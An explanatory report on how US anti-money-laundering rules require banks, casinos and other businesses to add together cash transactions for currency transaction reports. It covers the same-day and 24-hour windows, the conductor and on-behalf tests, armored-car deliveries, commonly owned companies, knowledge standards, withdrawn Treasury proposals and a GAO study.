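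The proposal would also have required a business to include "all of its offices and records, wherever they may be located", not just its domestic branches. FinCEN's reason was that a bank might run its crypto service through a different corporate structure, and from different places, than its ordinary banking.

Greenberg Traurig (2020), a law firm, pointed out that the cash rule had no such worldwide requirement. It also told FinCEN to address the mismatch between the 24-hour period for crypto and the business day for cash, so that banks could comply effectively. The objection had some force, since a bank would have needed to add up a customer's cash by posting date and his crypto over 24 hours. The bank would not have combined the two totals, so $6,000 in cash and $6,000 in crypto on one morning would have required no report.

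FinCEN (2026) withdrew the proposal on October 5, 2026, citing the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda and its efforts to make digital asset rules "fit-for-purpose". FinCEN did not discuss the 24-hour window in the announcement.

### Why one day?

When the Treasury issued the rule in 1987, it gave no reason for choosing one day as the period. Most of the comments on the provision were about the knowledge standard and whether banks would have to buy new computer systems, and the Treasury answered them without discussing whether a week or a month might work better. FinCEN didn't explain the period either when it reorganized the rule in 1998.

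The most likely reason for the same-day rule is convenience. Banks already closed their books every day, and the Treasury wanted to assure them that they wouldn't need new systems. A 30-day window would have required a running total for each customer, which would have been hard for a bank that still kept some of its records by hand. This reason is weaker now that software can easily keep such totals, and in 2020 FinCEN was willing to ask for a rolling 24-hour total. But a longer window would also produce more reports on ordinary customers, however good the software is.

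### Cash in and cash out

Under section 1010.313, banks total cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 on the same day does not trigger a CTR. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits would be a more harmful mistake than adding them together, because a customer could then hide a $50,000 deposit by withdrawing $45,000 in different bills.

The totals also include cash that doesn't go into or come out of an account. If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash and then pays $5,000 in cash for a cashier's check, the bank has received $11,000 and must report it. If he exchanges $6,000 in small bills for hundreds, the bank has received $6,000 and paid out $6,000, and neither total reaches $10,000. Foreign banknotes also count as currency, so a customer can't stay below the threshold by bringing part of the money in euros.

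### Accounts exempt from reporting

Banks may exempt some customers that regularly handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants, to avoid filing CTRs on their routine deposits. This raises the question of whether exempt deposits still count toward the customer's total.

The Treasury answered this question in Ruling 89-2, now posted as FinCEN's *When a customer has established bank accounts for each of several establishments* (1989). The ruling concerned a company with two restaurants and a wholesale food business, each with its own account at the same bank. The bank had exempted the two restaurant accounts from reporting, and each exemption at the time had a dollar limit. The company made all the deposits in the example on one business day.

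| Account | Cash deposited | Exemption limit | Amount the bank counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First restaurant | $30,000, in two deposits of $15,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| Second restaurant | $35,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| Wholesale business | $9,000 | None | $9,000 |
| Total | $74,000 | | $39,000 |

The bank totals each account's deposits and compares the total with that account's limit. The second restaurant stayed within its limit, so the bank leaves out its $35,000. The first restaurant went over, so the bank counts the whole $30,000, not just the $5,000 above the limit. It then adds the $9,000 from the wholesale account, which would not have required a report by itself, and files one CTR for $39,000.

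A $5,000 drop in deposits could have reduced the reported amount from $39,000 to zero. If the first restaurant had deposited $25,000, it would have been within its limit, and the bank would have left out that account too. Only the wholesale account's $9,000 would have remained, so the bank would have filed nothing.

FinCEN warns that the ruling's references to exemptions are out of date. In 1994 Congress told the Treasury to seek to cut the number of CTRs from banks and similar institutions by at least 30 percent. The old system of dollar limits on exemptions was so complicated that some banks found it cheaper to report every transaction than to exempt anyone. In 1998 FinCEN abolished the limits and let banks exempt a qualifying customer's transactions whatever the amount, although banks still had to watch for suspicious activity. A bank could apply the exemption to some or all of the customer's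 eligible accounts.

If the company in the ruling qualified for exemption today, its bank would not file the CTR for $39,000. If all three accounts were exempt, the bank would have no deposits to count, and if only the restaurant accounts were exempt, it would count just the $9,000 in the wholesale account, which is below the threshold. Banks still leave exempt deposits out of the total, but the limits that complicated the 1989 calculation no longer apply.

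### One customer's week

In the following example, the customer has no exemption and makes every weekday transaction before the bank's cut-off time. The bank posts Saturday's transactions on Monday.

| When | What she does | Total for the business day | CTR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Deposits $9,000 | $9,000 in | No |
| Tuesday | Deposits $9,000 | $9,000 in | No |
| Wednesday | Deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another | $11,000 in | Yes |
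| Thursday | Deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 | $6,000 in, $5,000 out | No |
| Friday | Deposits $10,000 | $10,000 in | No |
| Saturday and the next Monday | Deposits $6,000, then $5,000 | $11,000 in | Yes |

She deposits $56,000 in all, and the two CTRs cover $22,000 of it. Friday's deposit escapes because it comes to exactly $10,000.

The $18,000 she deposits on the first Monday and Tuesday is more than the amount on either CTR, but the bank doesn't combine deposits from two business days. A Treasury ruling in the Federal Reserve's *Bank Secrecy Act Manual* (1997) likewise found that a bank owed no CTR for a person's cash purchases of cashier's checks because they did not exceed $10,000 in one business day. If the depositor spread her money out to avoid a report, she may have committed the separate offense of structuring, and the bank may have to file a SAR.

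The results also depend on what time she makes each deposit. If the bank's cut-off is 2 p.m. and she makes the first Monday's deposit at 3 p.m., it counts as a Tuesday deposit, and the bank must report $18,000. If she makes Friday's deposit at 3 p.m., the bank adds it to the deposits from Saturday and the next Monday, and the second CTR is for $21,000 instead of $11,000.

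## Whose transactions are added together?

The same-day rule in the eCFR covers transactions "by or on behalf of any person". "By" refers to the conductor, who hands over or receives the cash, and "on behalf of" refers to whoever the conductor is acting for. The bank has to total the cash for each conductor and for each person on whose behalf a conductor acts.

### The conductor test and the on-behalf test

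FinCEN's 2012 guidance, *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership*, describes two separate tests. A bank must file a CTR if it knows that transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a business day were conducted either by one person or on behalf of one person, which can be a company.

In FinCEN's example, a man deposits $5,000 in cash in his own account and, later that day, $6,000 in cash in his employer's account. Neither account has received more than $10,000, but the man has deposited $11,000 in total. If the bank knows he made both deposits, it must file a CTR that lists both him and his employer as persons on whose behalf he acted, even though only $6,000 went into the employer's account.

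The on-behalf test adds together transactions that different people make for the same person. It covers the Treasury's 1987 example, described in an NASD notice, of two people who together put more than $10,000 into one account "though neither deposited a reportable amount".

Every deposit has both a conductor, who makes it, and a person on whose behalf it is made, so the same cash can count toward two people's totals. Suppose that in FinCEN's example a colleague also deposits $5,000 into the employer's account that day.

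| Deposit | Whose total as conductor? | Whose total as person on whose behalf? |
|---|---|---|
| The man puts $5,000 in his own account | The man's | The man's |
| The man puts $6,000 in the employer's account | The man's | The employer's |
| The colleague puts $5,000 in the employer's account | The colleague's | The employer's |

The man has conducted $11,000 in transactions and the employer has received $11,000, although the bank took in only $16,000, because the $6,000 deposit counts toward both totals.

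The result is less clear if the man deposits $6,000 for his employer and his wife deposits $5,000 in his account. FinCEN's guidance describes two separate totals, one for transactions a person conducts and one for transactions conducted on his behalf. On that reading, the man's totals are $6,000 and $5,000, so the bank files nothing. The regulation could also be read as combining the two deposits, since each was made either by him or on his behalf.

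### Armored cars

The conductor test is awkward for people who carry other people's cash. If an accountant deposits $4,000 for each of three clients, he has conducted $12,000 in transactions, and the bank must file a CTR if it knows he made all three deposits. An armored car driver likewise deposits cash for several businesses every working day, and those businesses may be unrelated.

Whether the driver is a conductor depends on whose instructions the armored-car company follows. If the bank hired the company, the driver is the bank's agent. FinCEN explains in a footnote to the 2012 guidance that a customer who gives cash to the bank's agent is dealing directly with the bank. The conductor is therefore the customer or the customer's employee. In an example from FinCEN (2013), an armored-car company working for Bank A picks up $21,000 in cash from Jack's Restaurant and deposits it in Bank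 A's account at the Federal Reserve. Bank A must file a CTR even though the cash never goes to one of its branches.

If the customers hired the armored-car company, the driver is acting for them. FinCEN's *Treatment of Deposits by Armored Cars for Currency Transaction Report (CTR) Purposes* (2009) concerned a bank with four unrelated business customers that used the same armored-car company. FinCEN told the bank to file a CTR whenever a delivery totaled more than $10,000, list every business whose cash was in the delivery, and give as much information as it could about the driver. If each business had sent $3,000, all four would have appeared on a CTR for $12,000.

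The bank also had to add each business's share of the delivery to any other cash the business deposited that day. The bank had suggested that this served no purpose, but FinCEN replied that a customer could otherwise obscure its deposits, and possibly avoid a CTR, by always using a carrier that also handled other customers' cash. That seems right, since a shop could otherwise send $9,000 by armored car and another $9,000 with its manager.

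Adding up cash by driver was harder to defend. Banks told FinCEN that they often struggled to get drivers' personal details. They also said they couldn't always tell, within the 15 days allowed for filing, whether an armored-car company had made a delivery for the bank or for a customer. The armored-car companies said their drivers were reluctant to provide personal information and that collecting it created security risks.

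FinCEN granted an exception in *Treatment of Armored Car Service Transactions* (2013), though it said that any one of these reasons alone might not have justified it. When an armored-car company acts for a customer or a third party, the bank now adds up the deliveries by customer only. If the bank has to identify who delivered the cash, it can name the armored-car company instead of the driver.

FinCEN illustrated the change with a day's deliveries at an imaginary Bank B. The table shows three of the bank's customers, who had each hired the carriers.

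| Customer | Carrier One | Carrier Two | Carrier Three | Customer's total | CTR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Brown | $9,000 | | | $9,000 | No |
| Mr. Edwards | | | $8,600 | $8,600 | No |
| Mr. Foster | $3,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 | Yes |

Foster can't avoid a CTR by dividing his $12,000 among three carriers. Carrier One also delivered $12,000, but the bank doesn't have to file a separate CTR on that total, so Brown's $9,000 goes unreported. Under the 2009 ruling, if one driver had brought both of Carrier One's deliveries, the bank would have had to list Brown and Foster together.

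Sometimes the instructions come from a third party. In another of FinCEN's examples, a Mexican currency exchange business sends $20,000 by armored car to Mr. Green's bank account. The CTR lists both Green and the exchange business as persons on whose behalf the carrier made the deposit, so the same cash can count for two people even under the on-behalf test. A carrier that does this kind of work may itself be a money transmitter. Carriers that don't qualify for an exemption have the same duties as other money transmitters, including filing CTRs (FinCEN, 2014).

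Regulators lose little useful information under this exception, because a driver has no stake in the cash and the bank still has to total each customer's deposits. The exception applies only to armored-car companies, so the accountant with three clients still triggers a CTR.

### Several companies with one owner

The on-behalf test also requires the bank to decide what counts as one person. The restaurants and the wholesale business in the Treasury's 1989 ruling on exemptions all belonged to one company, so they counted as one person. It is less clear whether businesses count as one person if their owner has set up a separate company for each.

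A bank asked FinCEN about this in 2001. Its customer, whom FinCEN called Mr. Smith, was the primary owner of three businesses that sold and serviced ATMs. Each business had its own tax number and its own account at the bank. Employees of each business withdrew cash during the day, and if one account ran short, the money came from the other two. The businesses paid all their employees from one of the accounts.

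In Ruling 2001-2, *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), FinCEN concluded that the bank should combine the withdrawals. If an employee of each business took out $4,000, for example, the bank would have to report $12,000 in cash out. FinCEN based its conclusion on the shared payroll and pooled accounts, which showed that Smith did not run the businesses separately. It said that common ownership alone would not have required the bank to combine the withdrawals.

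FinCEN limited the ruling to Smith's circumstances, and banks asked for more general guidance. In the 2012 document, FinCEN responded with a presumption that "separately incorporated entities are independent persons". It based this presumption on company law, citing a legal encyclopedia's statement that a corporation's identity is distinct from its owners'.

A bank can set the presumption aside if it finds that the companies do not operate independently of each other or of their owner. FinCEN gives three examples of evidence for this:

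- The companies have the same employees and the same address.
- One company's account repeatedly pays another company's expenses.
- The companies' accounts repeatedly pay the owner's personal expenses.

The examples are slightly stricter than those in the Smith ruling, which did not include the word "repeatedly" and mentioned shared employees without a shared address. So a single emergency loan from one company to another is probably not enough.

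FinCEN describes two companies, A and B, with the same owner and address, that continually mix their money. The bank has already decided that they are not independent. On the same day, an employee of Company A deposits $6,000 in A's account and an employee of Company B deposits $5,000 in B's account. The bank should file a CTR for $11,000 that lists both companies. It isn't automatically required to list the owner, according to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026).

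The result would be different for a family that Kristen C. (2012) described in *CTR*, a thread on a forum for bank staff. The family owned five businesses with different tax numbers, and different people deposited the businesses' cash at one branch in Pennsylvania and another in New Jersey. Someone replied, based on the 2012 guidance, that the bank should not combine the deposits if the businesses were separate legal entities and operated that way. If each business deposited $3,000, the bank would receive $15,000 in total and file no CTR, because neither test would be met.

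The presumption applies only to deciding on whose behalf the deposits were made. If one family member had made all five, that person would have deposited $15,000, and a bank that knew this would have to file a CTR even if the businesses were fully independent.

The presumption also doesn't help an owner who has not formed a company. A sole proprietorship, a business that an individual runs without incorporating it, is not a separate legal person from its owner, as FinCEN (2020) noted in a ruling on how to complete CTRs for such businesses. BankersOnline reported that FinCEN suspended the ruling in April 2020 until further notice, but the legal point doesn't depend on it. Suppose a woman owns a bakery and a flower shop as sole proprietorships, and on the same day a bakery employee deposits $6,000 in cash and a flower shop employee deposits $5,000. Both deposits are on her behalf, so the bank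 must report $11,000. If she incorporates the two shops separately and keeps their money apart, the same deposits require no CTR.

### When the bank decides that companies are not independent

FinCEN says that once a bank decides that companies are not independent, it should combine their transactions "going forward". Suppose Company A starts paying Company B's rent in January, and in June the bank notices and decides that the companies are not independent. If their employees deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on a day in July, the bank files a CTR. It doesn't have to file one for a day in March when they deposited the same amounts.

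FinCEN does not explain this choice, but it follows fairly naturally from the presumption. In March the bank was supposed to treat the companies as separate, so it made no mistake by not filing. Signs such as repeated payments also take time to appear. If each new finding applied to the past, the bank would have to recalculate months of daily totals and file CTRs long after the usual deadline.

The drawback is that a bank can delay CTRs by delaying its decision, since FinCEN sets no deadline for reviewing companies with a common owner. FinCEN also doesn't define how many payments count as "repeatedly", and it says there are "no universal rules". The bank is to rely on information it obtains in the ordinary course of business. Two banks could therefore reach different conclusions about the same pair of companies, and only one of them would file CTRs on the owner's cash.

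Once a bank has decided whether companies that share an owner are independent, it should combine the transactions of those that are not and keep the others separate. It therefore can't add together the transactions of all companies that share an owner just to be safe. FinCEN repeated this in May 2026, saying that a bank should presume such companies are independent unless the bank has "an affirmative reason to believe otherwise".

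### How many thresholds can one owner have?

Banks can apply the presumption easily. A bank already knows which company holds each account, so it can total that company's cash without investigating who owns it. Combining companies by owner would also be difficult when owners only partly overlap. Suppose Anna owns half of a café with her brother and half of a garage with a friend. If sharing an owner were enough to combine the two businesses, a busy day at the garage could cause the café to be reported on a CTR, even though the brother and the friend had never met.

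But the presumption also means that an owner can get another $10,000 threshold by forming another company. Someone with five companies could deposit $9,000 a day for each, or $45,000 in total, without a CTR. To keep the conductor test from combining the deposits, she could send five different employees. Since the 2013 ruling, she could also have one armored car deliver all $45,000, because the bank adds up armored-car deliveries by customer and each company is a separate customer. If she ran the five businesses as one company, the bank would have to report the whole amount.

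By looking for the evidence FinCEN describes, banks would probably catch careless owners more often than determined evaders. Smith let his businesses draw on each other's accounts, where the bank could see it. An owner who formed companies to avoid CTRs could read FinCEN's guidance and give each company its own address, staff and expenses. This would cost money, but the companies would look to the bank much like those of an honest owner who kept good books.

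If she formed the companies or divided the cash among them to avoid CTRs, she could still be guilty of structuring. The FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a chapter of the manual for bank examiners, notes that ownership information may help a bank recognize transactions with no apparent purpose except to avoid a CTR. The bank would then have to consider filing a SAR. BankersOnline advised a bank to monitor three companies' activity together, but not to combine their cash for CTRs just because they had the same owner.

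These safeguards are weaker than aggregation because they depend on someone becoming suspicious. The bank has to notice how the companies are run and, if they appear independent, judge whether the owner is trying to avoid a report.

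## What must a bank know before it has to add transactions together?

Suppose a customer deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day, and each teller knows about only one of the deposits. The bank must add them together as $11,000 only if it "has knowledge" that both were made by or on behalf of the same person. The rule itself does not define what counts as a bank's knowledge.

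### What counts as knowledge

The Treasury's 1987 rule changed "is aware" to "has knowledge". In the preamble, the explanatory text published with the rule, the Treasury said the new term covered anything known to a partner, director, officer or employee. The term also covered "any existing system at the institution that permits it to aggregate transactions", according to the text that NASD reprinted. So a bank whose computer adds up each customer's cash across branches can't avoid a report by leaving the totals unread.

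The Treasury added that knowledge includes willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth. It took the idea from *United States v. Jewell*, a 1976 drug-smuggling case in the Ninth Circuit. If a bank suspects that a customer is splitting her cash to avoid a report, and asks no questions so that it can stay ignorant, the law treats the bank as if it knew.

Willful blindness requires actual suspicion, so it doesn't cover a bank that was only careless. Form 8300 has a stricter standard for payments more than 24 hours apart. A business must count them together if it had "reason to know" they were connected.

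| What the bank has | Does it know about the $11,000? |
|---|---|
| A computer that totals each customer's cash across branches | Yes, even if nobody looks at the total |
| Separate branch records, and one employee who learns of both deposits | Yes |
| Separate branch records, and a teller who suspects splitting but deliberately doesn't ask | Yes, through willful blindness |
| Separate branch records, and two tellers who each know of one deposit | Probably not |

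The last row is uncertain. The rule's preamble refers to the knowledge of "a" partner, director, officer or employee, which suggests that one person has to know about both deposits. But two months after the Treasury published the rule, the First Circuit let a jury add together what different employees of the Bank of New England knew.

### Why a bank might prefer not to know

The Treasury promised in the rule's preamble that no bank would have to buy a new system or improve its old one. It only urged banks already shopping for computers or software to consider whether the product could add transactions together. The Treasury also cited this promise when it explained why the rule would cost the economy far less than $100 million. Federal agencies had to analyze the costs and benefits of any rule likely to cost that much or more.

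The promise was reasonable in 1987, when some banks could not have calculated a customer's total across all their branches by the end of the day. But it gave banks that bought better software more duties. Suppose two banks each have 20 branches. One buys a system that links them, and must then file a CTR whenever the system shows a customer passing $10,000. The other keeps separate records and only has to file when its employees notice that a customer has passed $10,000. The second bank saves the cost of the software and the extra filings, and it may also attract customers who would rather avoid CTRs.

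The doctrine of willful blindness does little about a bank's decision not to adopt new software, because the bank is not refusing to ask about a particular customer it suspects.

By 1990 the Treasury had acknowledged that some institutions had chosen to rely on what their staff knew. It did not accuse them of trying to avoid reports, and many probably wanted to save money. At a small bank with little cash business, employees might well notice a customer who came in twice.

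### Casinos

Casinos have their own aggregation rule, section 1021.313 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Aggregation*, 2010). Under this rule, they total cash in and cash out over a "gaming day" instead of a business day. For a casino that never closes, the gaming day is the 24-hour period it uses for its books, and all its divisions must use the same one, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). If the gaming day ends at 6 a.m., a customer who buys $6,000 of chips at 11 p.m. and another $5,000 at 2 a.m. has spent $11,000 in one gaming day.

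The text of the casino rule also defines knowledge. A casino knows about a customer's transactions if any employee, officer or owner learns of them on the job, "including knowledge from examining the books, records, logs" and computer files that the casino keeps. The definition covers what someone learns by examining the records, not everything the records contain. A casino does not have to search its records just to find transactions to add together, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Casino Recordkeeping, Reporting, and Compliance Program Requirements* (2007).

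In practice a casino can rarely leave its records unread, because it must have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions and must use any automated data systems it has to help it comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. If an employee checking the records for suspicious activity finds that a customer's cash purchases came to $12,000, the casino then knows about them and must file a CTR.

Casinos often find such totals after the gaming day is over, a process FinCEN calls "after the fact aggregation". If the customer has already left without giving her name, address and Social Security number, the casino must search for them in its other records, including credit accounts and the tax forms it files on gambling winnings.

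Whether a casino must add a player's transactions together can depend on what it chooses to record. Many casinos give regular players a club card to insert in slot machines, which lets the casino track each player's spending. Suppose a player feeds $6,000 in banknotes into slot machines while using her card, and buys $5,000 of chips at a table. If the casino knows about both from its records, it must file a CTR for $11,000. If she had played without the card, the machines would have counted the notes but not linked them to her. The casino leaves coins out of the total because a player may be putting back coins she has just won.

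FinCEN warned that a casino could face enforcement action if it stopped its software from counting each player's banknotes ("turning off the dollar counter") to avoid learning of reportable transactions. The same applied if it asked its supplier to leave such a tool out of the next upgrade.

The Treasury's 1987 promise to banks covered only systems they had never bought. A casino that switches off a counter it already owns will miss the same reports as an institution that never bought one, but its motive is easier to infer because it can't claim it was saving money on equipment.

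A casino that knows about the transactions also can't use a lack of information about the customer as an excuse. Some casinos filed incomplete currency transaction reports on chip buyers and asked for the missing details only if the customer came back on another day. FinCEN's 2012 guidance rejected this "two-strike" system because a casino must ask the customer for the details when it has a reasonable chance to do so.

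### The 1990 proposal to make aggregation systems mandatory

In September 1990 the Treasury proposed requiring certain institutions to have an aggregation system because, it said, many transactions still went unreported at institutions that had no system for adding them up. The text appears in the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Proposed Bank Secrecy Act Amendments Regarding Aggregation of Currency Transactions* (1990). At a large bank with unlinked branches, a customer could avoid a CTR "by merely going from branch to branch".

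| Institution | Would it need a system? | What would the system have to capture? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with deposits over $100 million | Yes | Cash going into or out of account holders' accounts |
| Smaller banks | No | |
| Check cashers, currency dealers and money transmitters of any size | Yes | Every customer's cash transactions |
| Casinos, securities brokers and the Postal Service | No | |

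The Treasury chose $100 million after looking at the size of the banks that filed the most CTRs and considering that many banks of that size had several branches. It offered to change the figure in response to comments.

It proposed no minimum size for check cashers, currency dealers and money transmitters because it thought evaders were moving to them. Banks had become better at spotting structuring, while these businesses generally lacked the banks' training programs and regular government inspections.

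The proposal would have let an institution use a manual system. A bank's system wouldn't have had to capture cash transactions by people without accounts, or transactions that didn't affect an account, such as selling a traveler's check for cash. Many of the court cases of the 1980s had involved people who went from bank to bank or branch to branch buying cashier's checks with cash. A bank could have met the proposed requirement with a system that missed these purchases, although it would still have had to add up any it knew about.

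The Treasury estimated that 15,000 institutions, only 1,000 of them banks, would have to introduce a system. It expected them to file 1 million more CTRs a year, on top of the roughly 6.5 million already filed, and estimated that paperwork would increase by 17 percent. The additional reports would have averaged about 67 a year for each institution. The Treasury didn't divide the million between banks and other businesses, so the number could have differed greatly between a big bank and a corner check casher.

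If the Treasury had adopted the proposal, the covered institutions could no longer have saved money by doing without a system. Their duty would also have been clearer. It is much easier for an examiner to check whether a bank has a system than to check what its tellers knew on a particular day.

### Why the Treasury withdrew it

The Treasury never adopted the proposal, and announced in October 1994 that it had dropped the plan (*Withdrawal of Proposed Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations*, 1994).

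By then many institutions had already installed aggregation systems. Some had done so because they expected the Treasury to make the rule final. Others found that the systems saved money and helped with management and marketing, since a bank that can total a customer's cash can also see how much business she brings. The Treasury expected institutions to keep the systems for these benefits after it withdrew the rule.

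The Treasury was also trying to reduce the burden of the Bank Secrecy Act, and it cited the costs the proposal would impose on institutions without automated systems. In the same year, Congress told the Treasury to seek a large cut in the number of CTRs, and a rule that produced another million would have worked against that goal.

The Treasury had also come to prefer a different approach after consulting the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group, a committee of 30 representatives from finance, other businesses and government. The group thought institutions would do better to spend their resources on detecting and reporting suspicious transactions, and on "know your customer" programs, in which a bank learns who its customers are and what business to expect from them. Congress had authorized suspicious activity reports in 1992, so the Treasury could now require banks to report a customer who seemed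 to be splitting up cash transactions, even if her total stayed below $10,000.

The argument has some force, because a daily total doesn't show why a customer brought in the cash. But a bank can use daily totals to find suspicious customers. If its branches don't share records, nobody may notice that the same woman deposits $9,000 at three of them. The Treasury made few changes to reduce CTR reporting and aggregation after SARs began, as GAO noted, so banks had to keep aggregating transactions as well as file SARs.

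### What the rise from 51 to 70 percent shows

As evidence of progress, the Treasury reported that the share of CTRs covering multiple transactions had risen from 51 percent in 1990 to 70 percent in 1993. It attributed the rise to greater awareness of the law and the availability of automated systems.

The notice gives no total for 1993, so the percentages alone can't be used to calculate how many more such reports institutions filed. The table uses the earlier estimate of 6.5 million reports a year as the total for 1990, which gives about 3.3 million multiple-transaction reports. It then shows what a 70 percent share would mean in 1993 under different assumptions.

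| Assumption | All CTRs in 1993 | Multiple-transaction CTRs in 1993 | Increase since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-transaction reports stayed the same | 4.7 million | 3.3 million | None |
| The total stayed the same | 6.5 million | 4.6 million | 1.2 million |
| Single-transaction reports stayed the same | 10.6 million | 7.4 million | 4.1 million |

The possibility in the first row is unlikely because the number of CTRs had been growing steadily for two decades. Institutions therefore probably filed many more reports on multiple transactions, perhaps more than the million the Treasury had expected from a mandatory rule.

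It is harder to say why the share rose. The proposal was pending from September 1990 until after the end of 1993, so the figures can't show what banks would have done without the threat of a rule. Software was also becoming more widely available, and banks might have bought it anyway. The notice has no figures from before 1990, which might have shown whether the share was already rising. It also doesn't compare institutions the proposal covered with those it left out.

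The rise might not have reached the businesses that worried the Treasury most. In 1990 the Treasury estimated that about 740 institutions, each filing more than 1,000 CTRs a year, accounted for 57 percent of all reports. If those institutions installed systems, the national share could rise a great deal even if thousands of small check cashers changed nothing.

The threat and the cheaper technology probably both mattered, at least for large banks. The episode is weak evidence that institutions will build such systems when no one threatens to require them.

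### What examiners expect now

The same-day rule still applies only to transactions the bank knows about, but bank examiners now expect more than the Treasury did in 1987. The FFIEC manual, in a section dated February 2021, makes management responsible for adding together cash transactions from all branches. A bank whose branches kept separate records would therefore have little excuse for not noticing the total.

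Examiners review the computer systems and other processes the bank uses to find reportable cash, according to the FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting Examination and Testing Procedures*. They also compare a sample of filed CTRs with the transactions the systems identified.

Another concern is that employees may override the system. Suppose the software combines two deposits under the name J. Smith, and an employee marks them as coming from two different people. The employee may be right, but a dishonest one could use the same override to help a customer avoid a CTR. In an earlier version of the procedures, the FFIEC told examiners to confirm that tellers couldn't override the system at all. The current manual suggests that a compliance officer or senior manager approve overrides, and that the bank review reports of them. It also advises that employees who complete CTRs generally shouldn't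 decide whether to file them.

The manual refers to "systems or practices", so it does not strictly require software. Examiners judge a bank's controls in light of its size, complexity and structure. A bank with one office might manage with a paper log, but a bank with hundreds of branches probably could not.

For large banks, examinations have therefore achieved much of what the Treasury proposed in 1990, without a change in the rule. But the manual applies only to banks. The IRS examines check cashers, currency dealers and money transmitters, which made up most of the 15,000 institutions that the Treasury thought had no system.

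### The work of adding up

For its 2024 study of CTRs, GAO interviewed representatives of 13 banks and credit unions and 11 industry groups. Many of them said that adding together transactions carried out by the same person was a key challenge.

A bank can total the cash deposited in an account from its own records, but those records may not show who brought the cash in. Suppose a man who isn't a customer deposits $6,000 in his employer's account and, later that day, $5,000 in a friend's. The bank's software can match the two deposits only if both tellers recorded his name. The first teller can't know whether he will come back that day, so the bank has to decide in advance whether tellers should ask for a depositor's name.

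The banks GAO interviewed had different policies on when to record who conducted a cash transaction. Some did so for every transaction, and others only for those of at least a low amount, such as $500. One large bank that started at $500 believed the aggregation rules required this, and complained that it often collected information it never needed. Three other large banks interpreted the rules differently and recorded who conducted a transaction only when it was above $10,000. GAO interviewed too few banks to show how common each policy is.

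The incentive from 1987 has therefore partly moved from buying software to recording names. The bank that starts recording names at $500 and the banks that start at $10,000 may all have excellent software. But if the man above makes his two deposits at different branches of a bank with the higher cutoff, the software has no names to match, and the bank probably doesn't know that he deposited $11,000.

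FinCEN partly accommodates this by letting a bank tick an "aggregate transactions" box on the CTR instead of naming the conductors. The bank can do so if it did not identify any of them, each transaction was below the threshold, and at least one took place at a teller's window. This helps when several unidentified people deposit a total of more than $10,000 into one company's account, because the bank can still total the cash by account. It doesn't help the bank discover that the same person deposited cash into two accounts.

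Two of the banks suggested that FinCEN drop the total for the person who conducts the transactions and keep only the total for the person on whose behalf they are made. Banks would then have less reason to question people who make small deposits, but they would no longer report a courier who deposits $9,000 in each of several strangers' accounts. FinCEN told GAO that it was asking for views on whether both totals were useful.

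Many representatives also said that aggregation increased their spending on staff and technology. GAO did not put a dollar figure on this.

One large bank described CTRs involving more than 750 people and businesses. Officials at Customs and Border Protection and at a federal center for drug and organized crime cases told GAO that such large aggregated reports may combine unrelated transactions, which makes the money hard to trace.

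These giant reports are rare. About 98 percent of the CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 listed five parties or fewer, and only 5,042 out of more than 167 million listed more than 500. Law enforcement agencies opened 95 percent of those 5,042 through FinCEN's database, compared with 5 percent of all CTRs. GAO cautioned that this higher rate doesn't make them more useful, since a report with hundreds of names will match many more searches.

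As a reason to keep aggregation, Drug Enforcement Administration officials told GAO that most drug sellers try to stay below $10,000 but may accidentally create a pattern of transactions that leads to an aggregated CTR or a SAR.

### Proposals since the GAO study

GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the aggregation requirements. FinCEN agreed, and said so again in a June 2025 letter, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Congress had already ordered the Treasury to review the CTR requirements, including aggregation, by January 2022. The Treasury missed that deadline, and FinCEN said in its 2025 letter that it was still working on the analysis.

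In August 2025, after a roundtable with the Treasury, the trade group America's Credit Unions (2025) wrote that aggregation "remains a significant concern", citing the work of tracking transactions by or on behalf of a member across branches. The group lobbies for the institutions that do this work, so it has an interest in reducing that work, but GAO heard similar complaints from banks.

A broader change may come through bank supervision. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for institutions' anti-money-laundering programs. FinCEN wants these programs to focus on the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act "rather than mere technical compliance", as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The rules would also require federal bank regulators to consult FinCEN before taking significant action against a bank over its program.

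If FinCEN adopts the proposal, examiners might be more forgiving of a bank whose software occasionally misses a total. A bank that knew a customer had passed $10,000 in a day would still have to file the CTR.

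## How do the 24-hour and twelve-month rules work for businesses that are not banks?

Car dealers, lawyers, landlords and other businesses that don't file CTRs report cash of more than $10,000 on Form 8300. Section 6050I of the tax code, which dates from 1984, requires these reports, and so does a parallel section that Congress added to the Bank Secrecy Act in 2001. The regulations are 26 CFR 1.6050I-1 for the tax code and 31 CFR 1010.330 for the Bank Secrecy Act. Their requirements and definitions are largely the same, according to the IRS's *Form 8300 History and Law* (2026), so a business can add up a customer's payments once and satisfy both.

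In 1984 Congress was mainly concerned with unpaid tax. The IRS's *National Office Technical Advice Memorandum* (2002), a ruling on two taxi companies, cites estimates from the 1984 law's legislative history. People who filed tax returns for 1981 left out an estimated $134 billion of income, and people who filed none failed to report another $115 billion. Illegal activities accounted for only $9 billion of the estimated $55 billion in lost revenue. The concern with unpaid tax may partly explain why the rule can cover a whole year, since people also pay income tax by the year.

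### Two periods with different jobs

A business uses the 24-hour period to help decide whether separate deals are related, and the twelve-month period to determine how long to keep adding up payments on one deal or on related ones.

Both rules depend on what counts as a single transaction. Under the tax regulation, the IRS's *Returns relating to cash in excess of $10,000*, a transaction is the "underlying event" that leads the payer to hand over cash, such as a sale, a lease or a loan. The 1972 bank regulation instead defined a transaction by the physical transfer of currency, so courts had to decide whether two trips to a teller were one transaction.

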